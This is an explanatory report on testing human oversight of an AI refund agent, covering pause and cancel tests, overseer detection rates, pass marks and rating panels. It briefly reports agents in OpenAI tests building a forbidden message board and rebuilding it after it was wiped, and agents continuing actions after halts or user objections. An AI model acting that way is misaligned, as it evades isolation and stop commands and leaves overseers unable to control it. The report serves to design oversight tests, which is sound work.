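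To confirm a safe state, the evaluator checks that every payment is accounted for, that the order records match the payments, and that no agent or scheduled retry is still active. If the payment service repeats failed payments after 15 minutes, a check one minute after the pause will miss them. OpenAI had a much larger problem of this kind in 2026, when agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up a message board during internal tests. According to Zhan and colleagues, OpenAI halted the tests and wiped the storage, but newly started agents built another board within two days.

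### Times, yes-or-no results and judgements

The table sorts the main results by the way an evaluator decides them.

| What the evaluator checks | Kind of result |
|---|---|
| Delay between pressing "pause" and the start of the last refund | Time |
| Time until the screen shows that it has lost contact with the agent | Time |
| Whether a paused agent, or an agent it started, can issue a refund | Pass or fail |
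| Whether an interrupted refund leaves matching records | Pass or fail |
| Whether a restart pays anyone twice | Pass or fail |
| Whether someone without permission can use a control | Pass or fail |
| Whether exactly one overseer has control after a shift change | Pass or fail |
| Whether the side effects of a pause are acceptable | Judgement |
| Whether the list of states is complete enough | Judgement |

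Almost every intervention has side effects, so the shop has to judge how much they matter. A 15-minute pause in a busy hour leaves 30 requests waiting. If the agent then processes them all within two minutes, the overseer can hardly check them, but if it works more slowly, customers wait longer. The shop has to decide which is worse, preferably before the test.

A count can supplement a yes-or-no result. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment that sent agents a halt in the middle of a task and recorded whether each agent ran any further commands and, if so, how many. A single refund from a paused agent fails the shop's requirement, but the number of refunds helps engineers tell a timing fault from a pause button that does nothing.

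### Confirming that an override exists

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into 66 verification activities. It classifies each as a control (process-based assurance such as documentation and organizational safeguards) or a test (an empirical evaluation of the system's behaviour). For manual override, the evaluator has to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time during operation. For supervisory control, the evaluator assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. The paper classifies both as controls, along with the other five activities for human agency and oversight.

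Manual override is oddly placed here, because a document can't establish that it works "at any time during operation". Buscemi and colleagues do classify encryption checks as tests, along with stress testing and deliberate fault injection. But they list the last two under technical robustness, so an evaluator who follows the list might stress the system without ever pressing the stop button.

One case study covers an AI system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Its entry for manual override records that engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and correct its labels during development. This is useful, but it doesn't show that anyone could override the system in a moving truck.

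An evaluator could do better by adding a test of manual override in each state. The mapping allows this, because Buscemi and colleagues describe controls and tests as complementary and invite others to extend their list. The control would still help establish who may use the override and whether the instructions explain it.

Khan's results suggest that the added test is worth the effort. All six frameworks had a way to cancel an agent's work, but in each, at least one kind of action still took effect after the cancellation. Five frameworks could ask a person for approval before an action, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead while the person was deciding. A shop using such a framework might still be deciding whether to approve a 400-euro refund when the agent issues a different one.

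How often this happens depends on the task. Khan ran four language models on LangGraph with tasks chosen to provoke the problem, and it occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the problem could rarely occur. When Khan sent every action through a separate gate outside the framework, none of the 1,200 runs had the problem. The gate works only if no action can bypass it, which is why the shop's requirement covers refunds "by any route".

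### Stop options in deployed agents

Buyers often have only the developer's documentation to rely on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four agents that acted autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented way to do this. Some business platforms could only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which is too broad a control for dealing with one wrong refund. Only ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions, so many may also have trouble meeting ISO/IEC's condition about showing the system's state.

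Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so an agent without a documented stop option may still have one, and the 20 documented options may not work in every operating state.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account. MuleSoft says its restore function returns the agent to its exact state before the stop. A buyer should test this with a half-finished payment, because an agent restored to a point before the confirmation arrived might send the payment again. MuleSoft advises customers to rehearse stopping and restoring an agent that isn't in live use.

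OpenAI has also changed its procedure for stopping its own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that, after an alert, OpenAI's staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That limit would be too long for the refund shop, because the agent issues 60 refunds in 30 busy minutes and the overseer could by then cancel only the last 20.

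## Testing whether people notice and intervene

A working cancel button doesn't help if the overseer never notices that a refund is wrong. An evaluator has to watch people doing the job to find out whether they notice errors, and the right kind of trial depends on what the overseer is meant to achieve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: handover, error detection and synergy.

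In a handover, a person takes over because the AI system has failed or reached the limit of what it can do. To test this, the evaluator makes the refund agent stop halfway through a request, for example by giving it a damaged order record, and ask the overseer to finish it. The evaluator measures how long the overseer takes to understand the situation and checks whether the customer gets the right refund. Handover is the least demanding form of intervention because the overseer doesn't have to discover the problem.

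In an error-detection test, nobody tells the overseer that something is wrong. The evaluator mixes wrong refunds with correct ones and counts how many of each the overseer stops. Counting only the wrong refunds would give a perfect score to an overseer who stopped everything.

Synergy means that the person and the AI system together do better than either would alone. Testing for it requires results on comparable cases from the agent alone, a clerk alone, and the agent with an overseer. Suppose the agent handles 200 refund requests and gets 180 right, but wrongly pays 20 customers the shop owes nothing. A clerk alone gets 188 right. An overseer stops 14 of the agent's 20 wrong refunds, but also 18 of the 180 correct ones.

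If a clerk later pays those 18 customers, only 6 requests end wrongly, and the agent and overseer together get 194 right. If nobody reviews the stopped refunds, the 18 customers never get their money and the total falls to 176, which is worse than having no overseer. The evaluator therefore has to follow every case to its end, even after the overseer presses "cancel".

Synergy is hard to achieve. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The shop may still want an overseer even without synergy, because preventing one very large wrong refund can matter more than reducing the total number of mistakes.

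### Setting up the trial

As in the nuclear drills, the evaluator should choose ordinary staff at random and give them their usual workload. The developer's engineers are poor substitutes because they know how the agent tends to fail. If two overseers normally share a shift, the evaluator should test them together. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

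The trial's workload should include productivity targets, because an overseer whose manager counts answered emails will probably check fewer refunds than one whose manager doesn't. The trial should also include quiet periods, since people are bad at staying attentive when they only have to watch.

Evaluators can combine results from different situations by weighting each result by how often its situation occurs. *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung* (Weitzel, Winner and colleagues, 2014), a report for Germany's federal road research institute, proposes a method of this kind for driver assistance systems. Suppose 70% of the agent's wrong refunds occur in quiet hours, when overseers miss 5% of them, and 30% occur in busy hours, when overseers miss 20%. The overall miss rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. A trial that covered only quiet hours would put it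 at 5%, just over half the true rate.

Participants should know that they are taking part in a trial, but not which refunds are wrong or when they will appear. The payment service can intercept the planted refunds so that no money leaves the shop. Ideally, nobody in the room knows which refunds the tester planted, because even a glance when one appears can give it away.

Testing at a plausible error rate takes longer but is often feasible. If one refund in 200 is wrong, an evaluator who wants 20 errors needs 4,000 refunds, or about 33 hours at a busy pace. Ten overseers can cover that in less than half a shift each. Each would see only about two errors, so the trial can measure the group's performance but not any one person's.

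### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. The overseer looks for signs that a refund is wrong, such as an amount higher than the order, and stops the refund once the signs seem strong enough. In the example above, the hit rate (the share of wrong refunds stopped) is 14/20 = 0.70, and the false-alarm rate (the share of correct refunds stopped) is 18/180 = 0.10.

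Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which indicates how well the overseer can tell wrong refunds from correct ones:

d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.52 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.8.

z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area to its left. The formula assumes that the suspiciousness of correct refunds follows a bell curve, and that wrong refunds follow the same curve shifted towards more suspicious. d′ is the size of that shift in standard deviations. An overseer who can't tell correct refunds from wrong ones stops the same share of each, so their d′ is zero.

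The table compares the overseer in the example, A, with three alternatives.

| | Wrong refunds stopped | Correct refunds stopped | Right decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer A | 14 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 88% | 1.8 |
| Overseer B, who stops refunds more readily | 18 of 20 | 54 of 180 | 72% | 1.8 |
| Somebody who stops every tenth refund without looking | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 82% | 0 |
| Nobody watching | 0 of 20 | 0 of 180 | 90% | – |

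The share of correct decisions is a bad measure on its own. When errors are rare, an overseer who approves everything is nearly always right, even though this is equivalent to having no overseer.

Sensitivity alone isn't enough either. A and B are equally good at telling wrong refunds from correct ones, but B needs less evidence before stopping a refund. B catches four more wrong refunds but also makes 36 more needless stops, so B is better only if a missed wrong refund costs more than nine times as much as a needless stop. If a wrong refund costs 40 euros and a needless stop costs 5 euros in staff time, A is slightly better. For 400-euro refunds, B is much better. The shop could tell its overseers to stop large refunds on less evidence, which wouldn't require them to get better at telling wrong refunds from correct ones.

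*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models acting as overseers on compliance tasks. It found that elaborate records of how the work was done led some models to confidently reject correct work, but didn't make the models miss errors. Those that rejected correct work could still tell it from faulty work as well as before, but they required more evidence to accept it. An accuracy score could not reveal this change. People may react differently to such records, but the same two rates, for missed errors and for rejected correct work, would show it.

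The evaluator should also report the raw counts, because 20 errors is a small sample. With 14 hits out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88% for the hit rate and from about 1.2 to 2.4 for d′. The interval for the false-alarm rate is narrower, 6% to 15%, because that rate is based on 180 cases. d′ and the two rates don't account for time, so a stop after the 10-minute cancellation window has to count as a miss.

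### Recording why an overseer missed an error

The hit rate shows that the overseer missed six wrong refunds, but not what the shop should change. To work that out, the evaluator needs a record of what was on the screen and what the overseer noticed, decided and did. Screen recordings and logs supply part of this record, and the rest has to come from an interview soon after the shift. Before revealing which refunds were wrong, the interviewer should ask what the overseer was thinking.

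Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for successful oversight, of which three concern monitoring and two concern intervening. The table applies them to the six missed refunds.

| What happened | Missing precondition | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One refund never appeared on the overseer's list | The information is available | Repair the list |
| Two appeared while the overseer was answering emails | The overseer detects it | Add an alert that covers the email window |
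| One looked correct because the agent's explanation sounded reasonable | The overseer interprets it correctly | Show the order total beside the refund |
| One looked wrong, but the overseer waited for the shift manager | The overseer is able to act | Put the authority to cancel in writing |
| One looked wrong, but the payment had already gone through | The intervention is feasible | Hold payments for longer |

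Only two of the six misses were lapses of attention, so replacing the overseer with a more attentive person would not prevent most of them.

Incidents outside the laboratory support separating these causes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) distinguishes between errors that nobody noticed, actions too fast for anyone to stop, and failed attempts to stop the agent. Among incidents with less autonomous systems, the most common kind of failed intervention, in 25 of 42 cases, was that the agent continued or went further after the user objected. An evaluator who records only that the agent was not stopped would wrongly blame the user in these cases.

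### Two ways to set a pass mark

Car makers and medical-device makers both test products with real users, but they decide very differently whether a product passes.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, sorts hazardous situations into controllability classes. C0 means controllable in general. In C1, at least 99% of drivers or other people involved can usually avoid harm, in C2 at least 90% can, and in C3 fewer than 90% can. The class, together with the severity and frequency of the hazard, determines how strict the development process has to be, so showing that a situation belongs in C2 instead of C3 can save a lot of work.

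Even this scheme depends on judgement. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the standard's definition of unreasonable risk, which refers to "valid societal moral concepts". The standard counts only injuries as harm, so the refund shop could copy the method but would have to define its own classes.

ACEA's *Code of Practice for the Design and Evaluation of ADAS* (2009), from the European car makers' association, lists three ways to give final proof that a driver assistance system is controllable: a panel of experts, a test with drivers who don't know what is coming, or a recommendation from the development team. For class C2, the driver test requires at least 20 valid trials. If all 20 drivers cope, the success rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence, which the industry rounds to 85%.

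That falls short of the 90% in the definition of C2. Weitzel and colleagues point out that showing 90% takes 29 drivers, all of whom have to cope. But such a test is also very hard to pass:

| True share of drivers who cope | Chance that 20 of 20 cope | Chance that 29 of 29 cope |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 5% |
| 95% | 36% | 23% |
| 99% | 82% | 75% |

A system that 95% of drivers can control is well within C2, but it would fail the stricter test about three times in four. If the evaluator allows one failure, the test needs 46 drivers to show that 90% can control the system. A developer who may repeat the 20-driver test up to five times and report only the best result has about an even chance of passing with a system that 90% of drivers can control. The acceptance criterion should therefore state how many attempts are allowed.

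Weitzel and colleagues add that the result strictly applies only to the situation in the test. They also describe a loophole in which a developer could divide driving into so many narrow situations that each seems extremely rare and so falls under the least strict safety levels.

The newer *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) lists 155 questions for developers, nine of them on controllability and customer tests. Developers have to consider whether drivers respond when they need to retake control and whether their behaviour changes over time, but the published questions set no minimum number of drivers. "No" can be an acceptable answer if the developer documents the reason.

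The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts even less weight on a success rate, and no percentage of successful participants is enough for a pass. In its 2016 guidance on human factors, the FDA asks makers of medical devices to test critical tasks, meaning those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. It recommends at least 15 participants from each user group, such as nurses and patients. The maker has to investigate the cause of every mistake and near miss on these tasks and decide whether a design change could reduce the risk.

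A test with 15 participants is too small to establish that the success rate is high, but large enough to reveal common problems. If a confusing label misleads one user in five, the chance that at least one of 15 participants makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or 96%. For a problem that affects one user in twenty, the chance is only 54%.

Suppose 20 of the shop's overseers each have to stop a wrong refund, and two press "reverse" while the payment is still open. The system fails under the car makers' rule. The shop can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 72% of its overseers would succeed, and it doesn't know what to repair. Under the FDA's approach, the evaluator asks the two what they thought the button did. If both thought "reverse" meant "undo", the developer can show only the button that works at that moment and repeat the test.

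The FDA's approach has the opposite weakness, because a developer can explain away each mistake by saying that the participant was nervous or careless. For the shop, it makes sense to combine the two approaches. A success rate fixed in advance determines whether the overseers do well enough, and the evaluator investigates every failure even if they meet that rate. Two failures in 100 trials may be acceptable if their causes are unrelated, but they are more worrying if both happened because the cancel button disappears on small screens, since everyone who uses such a screen will have the same problem.

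### Experiments on people overseeing AI

Recent experiments suggest that people catch visible failures much more easily than plausible mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. Every participant encountered correct code, code with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and code with a defect that the checks missed.

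Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects, often while highly confident. Some ran only general checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it and misread it. The researchers also recorded eye movements, heart activity, mouse clicks and the participants' own reports, and found that feeling vigilant was not the same as being vigilant. An evaluator shouldn't accept a participant's claim to have checked everything carefully, or a lot of clicking, as evidence of a check.

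The refund shop's trial should include both visible failures, such as a duplicate payment that triggers an error message, and silent ones, such as a refund of the right amount for the wrong item. If it contained only duplicate payments, the overseers' hit rate would probably be a poor measure of how well they catch the mistakes most likely to go unnoticed.

Better displays may help less than developers hope. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a system in which an AI agent uses a web browser while a person supervises. In the initial study, participants supervised three tasks at once. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical errors, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe collections and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In the one failed pizza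 order, the participant read and believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

The researchers then designed a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the last study, participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations), although 12 participants were too few to reliably detect a moderate improvement. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations, so a developer who measured only speed and confidence would have reported a clear success. Participants often justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable.

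These results fit older research on automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 flight experiment in which people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less with the automation present. In a 2020 study, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer.

The shop can measure automation bias by giving some clerks the same requests without the agent's decision. If these clerks recognize 90% of unjustified requests but the others stop only 70% of the agent's unjustified refunds, seeing the decision probably makes clerks less critical. Each group needs about 60 unjustified requests to distinguish these rates reliably. The trial should also include unjustified refunds that the monitoring software fails to flag, because clerks who rely on alerts may check nothing else.

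Oversight does help in some experiments. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite several studies in which people working with an agent got better results than the agent did alone. In one of them, Shao and colleagues found this with both real and simulated users, even though communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, reports an even clearer result from a driving trial at BMW. Twenty people drove on a highway in Phoenix, Arizona, with their hands off the wheel. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice triggered a sudden steering error that would have taken the car out of its lane. The car gave an urgent warning the first time but not the second.

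All 20 drivers steered back both times, and nobody crashed. The 18 drivers with usable video reacted within 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, and they were faster with the warning. The error with a warning always came first, so drivers had some practice before they met the one without a warning. The warning's true benefit may therefore be larger than measured.

The trial's result also depends heavily on how success is defined. Several cars crossed the lane marking with one wheel, and the safety drivers sometimes helped stabilize the car after a driver reacted very strongly. Witt and colleagues still counted every case as controllable, which is defensible because there was room on the shoulder. With a wall beside the lane, the same reactions might not have been good enough.

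In interviews afterwards, 8 of the 18 drivers said that the system, not the driver, had been responsible for the driving, yet all of them had intervened. What people say about their role can therefore be a poor guide to what they do. Some of these drivers reacted in time even though they felt no responsibility, and the programmers missed defects despite feeling careful.

The different results make sense given the tasks. Drivers can easily notice a car drifting out of its lane, and the correct response is obvious, whereas a wrong refund looks much like a correct one. The shop should therefore expect its overseers to perform more like the programmers than the drivers.

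### How far trial results carry over to ordinary work

People in a trial are more alert than usual because they know somebody is watching. The BMW trial also triggered errors only while the driver was attentive and there was little traffic nearby. This made the trial safer and the results easier to compare, but the results apply only to attentive drivers.

A trial is still useful when its participants are unusually alert. If alert overseers fail to catch wrong refunds, tired ones will hardly do better, so a failure is strong evidence against the system. A pass shows that an attentive person can do the task. To learn more from a pass, the evaluator can make the trial longer, so that participants get used to being observed, or plant errors during ordinary shifts.

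The frequency of errors is probably a bigger problem. Suppose overseer A has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and returns to ordinary work, where only one refund in 200 is wrong. Among 2,000 refunds, A would stop 7 of the 10 wrong ones and 199 correct ones. Only about 3% of A's stops would be justified, compared with 44% in the trial. Most people would respond by stopping fewer refunds. If A remains just as good at telling wrong refunds from correct ones (d′ stays at 1.8) but the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, the hit rate falls from 70% to 30%.

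Researchers have found a similar effect in visual search. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred contained one.

A trial in which one refund in ten is wrong can therefore make the overseers look much better than they will be in practice. If the shop can't test at a realistic error rate, it should at least test two rates and check whether the hit rate drops when errors are rarer. Airports address this problem with software that inserts fake images of weapons into luggage scans during normal shifts. The shop could similarly plant a few wrong refunds a week, as long as the payment service intercepts them. Having something to find may also help keep the overseers attentive. But the planted refunds have to look like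 real mistakes, or the overseers will learn to recognize only the planted ones.

Experience can make overseers more or less likely to notice problems and intervene. They learn what the agent's typical mistakes look like and where the buttons are. In the BMW trial, only one of the seven experienced users thought the system was responsible for the driving, compared with seven of the 11 without experience. But a long run of good results makes checking seem pointless. One of 12 people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they examined the AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

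A trial with new overseers can't show which effect will be stronger. The shop could repeat the trial after three months, using new cases with the same kinds of error and including some overseers who weren't in the first trial. If only the earlier participants do well, they have probably learned how the trial works rather than how to spot wrong refunds.

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which leaves a gap between research and practice. A general finding such as "people miss silent errors" is therefore a good reason to test for silent errors, but the percentage from another experiment is a poor estimate of how often the shop's overseer will miss them. An evaluator can narrow the gap by using the shop's refund requests, screens and staff, and by measuring the money wrongly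 paid out as well as the refunds the overseer stops.

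## Making expert judgement consistent

A trial shows what an overseer did, but not whether the action was appropriate. Suppose the overseer sees a refund of 400 euros that should have been 40 and pauses the whole agent for five minutes. The pause prevents the overpayment but delays refunds to about ten other customers. One refund manager may see this as sensible caution and another as an overreaction. Statement 8 on the shop's list leaves the question to experienced refund managers, so the result could depend on which managers the evaluator chooses. The choice matters less if all the managers rate the action against the same descriptions and look at the same evidence.

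### A scale with observable levels

Two raters can both call an action "fairly good" and mean different things. An anchored scale reduces this problem by describing, for each level, something that a rater can observe. For statement 8, the shop could rate each recorded scenario on four levels and count levels 3 and 4 as a pass:

| Level | What the rater observes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The overseer stops the largest loss visible on the screen, and no milder action would have done so | As for level 3, plus a list of the requests that the action held up |
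| 3 | The overseer stops that loss, but a milder action would have been enough | As for level 2, plus the payment service's log |
| 2 | The overseer acts on the fault, but the largest visible loss continues | The log of the overseer's actions and the screen recording |
| 1 | The overseer does nothing in time, or makes the loss larger | The log of the overseer's actions and the screen recording |

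Pausing the agent over a single wrong amount is now level 3, whether a manager considers it caution or overreaction. The anchors mention the largest visible loss because an overseer may be right to ignore a small wrong refund but stop a large one. If the fault never appeared on the screen, raters should mark the scenario as unratable, since the overseer had nothing to judge.

The third column stops a rater from awarding level 4 on a general impression. If the payment service's log is missing, nobody can confirm that the loss stopped, so the scenario can't score above level 2. This gives the developer a reason to keep the logs, though it may seem harsh on the overseer.

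### Rating, discussing and rating again

With the scale in place, a coordinator who doesn't rate anything can run the panel as follows:

1. Choose three to five refund managers who neither trained the overseers nor helped to build the agent.
2. Let them practise on a few scenarios that aren't part of the test.
3. Have each manager rate every scenario alone and note the evidence for each rating.
4. Compare the ratings and pick out the scenarios on which the managers differ.
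5. Let the managers discuss those scenarios, starting with the reasons for the most unusual rating.
6. Have everyone rate them again, in private.
7. Report the median, all individual ratings and the reasons of anyone who still disagrees.

The order matters because people who hear a senior colleague's opinion first tend to move towards it. The coordinator should also keep the first ratings, because only they show how consistently people apply the scale on their own. Future evaluators will probably have to use it without the same discussion.

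Dissent can help whoever makes the final decision. If four managers give level 3 and one gives level 1 because the overseer's action would have locked out the night shift, the fifth manager may have seen something the others missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two managers, A and B, rate 50 scenarios separately. Both pass 30 and both fail 8. A passes another 7 that B fails, and B passes 5 that A fails. They agree on 38 of 50, so their raw agreement is 0.76.

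Some of that agreement would occur even if neither had watched the recordings. A passes 37 scenarios (74%) and B passes 35 (70%). If they handed out passes at random at these rates, both would pass a scenario with probability 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.518, and both would fail it with probability 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.078. They would therefore agree 59.6% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

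κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.76 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) ≈ 0.41.

The managers' kappa was about 0.41, meaning they achieved about 41% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale from 1977, 0.41 counts as "moderate", though the scale's inventors admitted that its boundaries were arbitrary. With only 50 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.7.

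Kappa depends heavily on how many failures the scenarios contain. In the table, the raw agreement is 0.76 every time:

| Both pass | Both fail | They split | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 6 and 6 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 8 | 7 and 5 | 0.41 |
| 38 | 0 | 7 and 5 | −0.13 |

In the last row, the managers agree on three quarters of the scenarios but never on a failure, so their ratings are useless for finding failures. The evaluator should include enough scenarios that the system is likely to fail, and publish the four counts as well as kappa. When the ratings use all four levels of the scale, weighted kappa counts a difference of one level as less serious than a difference of three.

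To find the cause of a low kappa, the evaluator has to look at the 12 scenarios on which the managers disagreed. One manager was stricter on 7 and the other on 5, so neither is much stricter overall. If one had been stricter on all 12, that would suggest that they place the pass mark differently, which more practice scenarios might correct.

If most of the disagreements concern the same kind of event, the anchor is probably unclear. For example, an overseer might cancel each duplicate refund as it appears without pausing the agent. One manager gives level 3 because no money has left the shop, and the other gives level 2 because the agent is still issuing duplicates. The shop could add to the anchor that a loss counts as stopped only if it stays stopped without further action.

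Other splits arise because one manager checked the log and the other didn't, which calls for stricter rules on evidence. Sometimes both managers understand the anchor and the facts but disagree about how long customers may reasonably wait. Rewording the anchor won't resolve that, so the shop's management, or whoever else is entitled to decide, has to set a limit.

### Delphi and its relatives

Delphi is the best-known method for collecting expert judgements in rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator sends them a summary of all answers with reasons, and they may then revise their answers. In an early application, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs would cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last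 from 167 to 360.

The experts in that experiment converged, but nobody could check whether they had moved towards the truth. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed studies whose questions had checkable answers. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. In twelve studies, they were also more accurate than the average answer of people who never interacted, and in two they were less accurate. The review supports working in rounds, although many of the studies tested students on general knowledge instead of experts on their own field.

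Delphi suits estimates, such as how often a second alert will arrive during a sale. To judge whether an action is appropriate, people usually need to discuss what "appropriate" should mean. RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed a method for this problem in medicine. Typically, nine doctors read hundreds of short patient descriptions and rate from 1 to 9 how appropriate a given operation would be for each patient. They first rate alone, then meet, see how their ratings are spread, discuss the differences and rate again.

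An operation counts as appropriate for a type of patient if the median rating is 7 or higher and the panel doesn't disagree. The panel disagrees if at least three doctors rate the operation from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9, in which case the operation is classed as uncertain, whatever the median. This rule would also suit the refund shop, because it prevents a deeply divided panel from producing a confident result.

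In 1998, Paul Shekelle and colleagues tested whether different panels reach the same conclusions by having three separately chosen panels rate the same uses of two operations. Agreement between the panels (kappa) was only about 0.5 for identifying inappropriate operations. Even with a careful procedure and experienced doctors, then, the choice of panel affects the result considerably. If a lot depends on the result, the evaluator should probably convene a second panel for at least some of the scenarios.

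### Walkthroughs by specialists

A panel rates what overseers did. Specialists can also look for problems before any overseer uses the system, by going through a task one screen at a time. In a cognitive walkthrough, a method from the early 1990s, they ask four questions at every step. For cancelling a wrong refund, these would be:

- Will the overseer realize that this payment needs cancelling?
- Will the overseer notice the button?
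- Will the overseer understand that "cancel", and not "reverse", is the right button for an open payment?
- Will the overseer be able to tell afterwards that it worked?

Walkthroughs are cheap and can cover situations that are hard to stage, but a single specialist misses many problems. In 1990, Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich ran experiments on a related kind of inspection and found that individual evaluators discovered, on average, only 20% to 51% of the known usability problems. Combining the lists of three to five evaluators gave much better results. Morten Hertzum and Niels Ebbe Jacobsen reviewed several inspection and testing methods in 2001 and found that any two evaluators of the same system shared, on average, 5% to 65% of the problems they found.

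Low overlap between specialists' findings is the reason to use several people in a walkthrough, though it would be a problem in a rating panel. The specialists should work separately and then pool everything they find. Some of the pooled problems will be false alarms, so the evaluator should check the serious ones in a trial with real overseers. A walkthrough that finds nothing is weak evidence that the system is easy to control.

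### Three published schemes

Evaluators can take some of their criteria from three published schemes that cover human control, but each scheme requires quite different work from them.

VDE, a German association for electrical engineering and information technology, published the assessment scheme VDE SPEC 90012 in April 2022. VDE modelled the scheme's A to G grades on the energy labels of household appliances (VDE, 2022). *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) sets out the scheme. VCIO stands for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The scheme divides each value, such as accountability, into criteria, such as responsible human oversight. Each criterion has indicators, which are questions about the system, and each indicator has observables, which describe what an assessor would find at each grade.

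The assessor's main job is to pick the observable that fits. One indicator is whether a person can take over quickly because they understand the system's current state. For grade A, the developer must have designed the system so that a seamless handover is always possible, tested this under all operating conditions and documented it. Tests in the main modes of operation give a B, sporadic tests a C, and an untested design a D. A system whose developer neither designed nor tested a handover gets a G. These observables work well because two assessors who read the same test reports should usually choose the same grade.

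However, the assessor first has to decide how people are involved, and may skip the indicators written for other arrangements. The refund agent acts without approval while a person monitors it, so only one of the five oversight indicators applies, which covers whether the agent's decision parameters are transparent and whether someone can change them later. The assessor can skip the handover question, so the shop could get an A for human oversight even if no overseer had ever cancelled a payment in time.

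The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, by contrast, sets no minimum values in its *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023; first published in German in 2021), because suitable thresholds differ between applications. The developer derives criteria from the risks of the particular system, and the assessor examines whether the developer's argument is plausible, complete and appropriate.

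For human control, the assessor first rates the possible damage to people's ability to understand a situation and act, using a scale of low, medium or high. If the rating is low, the assessor examines human control no further. This first rating therefore has a large effect, and two assessors could easily disagree about whether the possible damage from a refund agent is low or medium.

If the examination continues, the developer assigns the system to one of four levels of autonomy and justifies the choice. The developer also documents when users can correct a decision, how they can recognize errors, and who may overrule the system. Shutdown scenarios must specify who switches the system off, how people will cope without it, and how the damage from a shutdown compares with the damage from continuing to run it. Poretschkin and colleagues add that dependence on the system must not make a shutdown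 impossible in practice. The refund shop would have this problem if no clerk still knew how to issue refunds by hand.

At the end, the assessor classes the remaining risks as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. The catalogue distinguishes three kinds of evidence (documents, test reports and process descriptions), but no measure in its chapter on human control requires a test report. An independent assessor can run tests anyway, which Poretschkin and colleagues say gives the assessment a higher level of assurance. Such tests seem essential for the pause button and the overseers.

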